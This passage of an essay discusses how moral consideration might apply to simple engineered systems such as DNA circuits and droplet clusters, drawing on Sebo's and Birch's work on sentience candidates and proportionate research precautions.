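One answer is to let moral consideration come in degrees too. This avoids an arbitrary line, but it could give large numbers of simple systems a great deal of moral weight. If a tube held 100 billion DNA origami devices, and each had a billionth of a person's moral claim, the tube would count as much as 100 people. Another answer is to choose a threshold, as the law does for adulthood. That would be easier to apply in practice, but people would have to set the threshold for moral and practical reasons, because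 scientists would not find one.

A 1 in 10 chance that a system is fully sentient differs from its being one-tenth sentient, though both can be reasons for caution. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argues that many more kinds of beings might matter morally than we usually suppose, and that this possibility is reason enough to give quintillions of individuals some consideration. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of recent books by Sebo, Jonathan Birch and Webb Keane, stresses how radical such conclusions could be if the beings are numerous and their interests conflict with ours.

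In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch sets a much higher standard for sentience candidates than Brunet and Halina set for their "candidates". He calls something a sentience candidate only if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to suggest what might harm the being and how to prevent it. A single-use DNA circuit fails both parts of this standard, because there is no positive evidence that it feels anything and nobody could say whether heating, freezing or diluting it would be better or worse for it.

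The imagined droplet cluster would deserve more attention, since it would learn to avoid damage and might have rhythms that affected all of it. Researchers could take inexpensive precautions, such as using the smallest cluster that answered their question, leaving out any signal that worked like pain unless the experiment needed it, and getting an outside review before they made the cluster larger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Birch also discusses citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and recommend a policy. An assembly could judge whether the precautions were proportionate to the risk, but the researchers would have to tell it what the droplets did.
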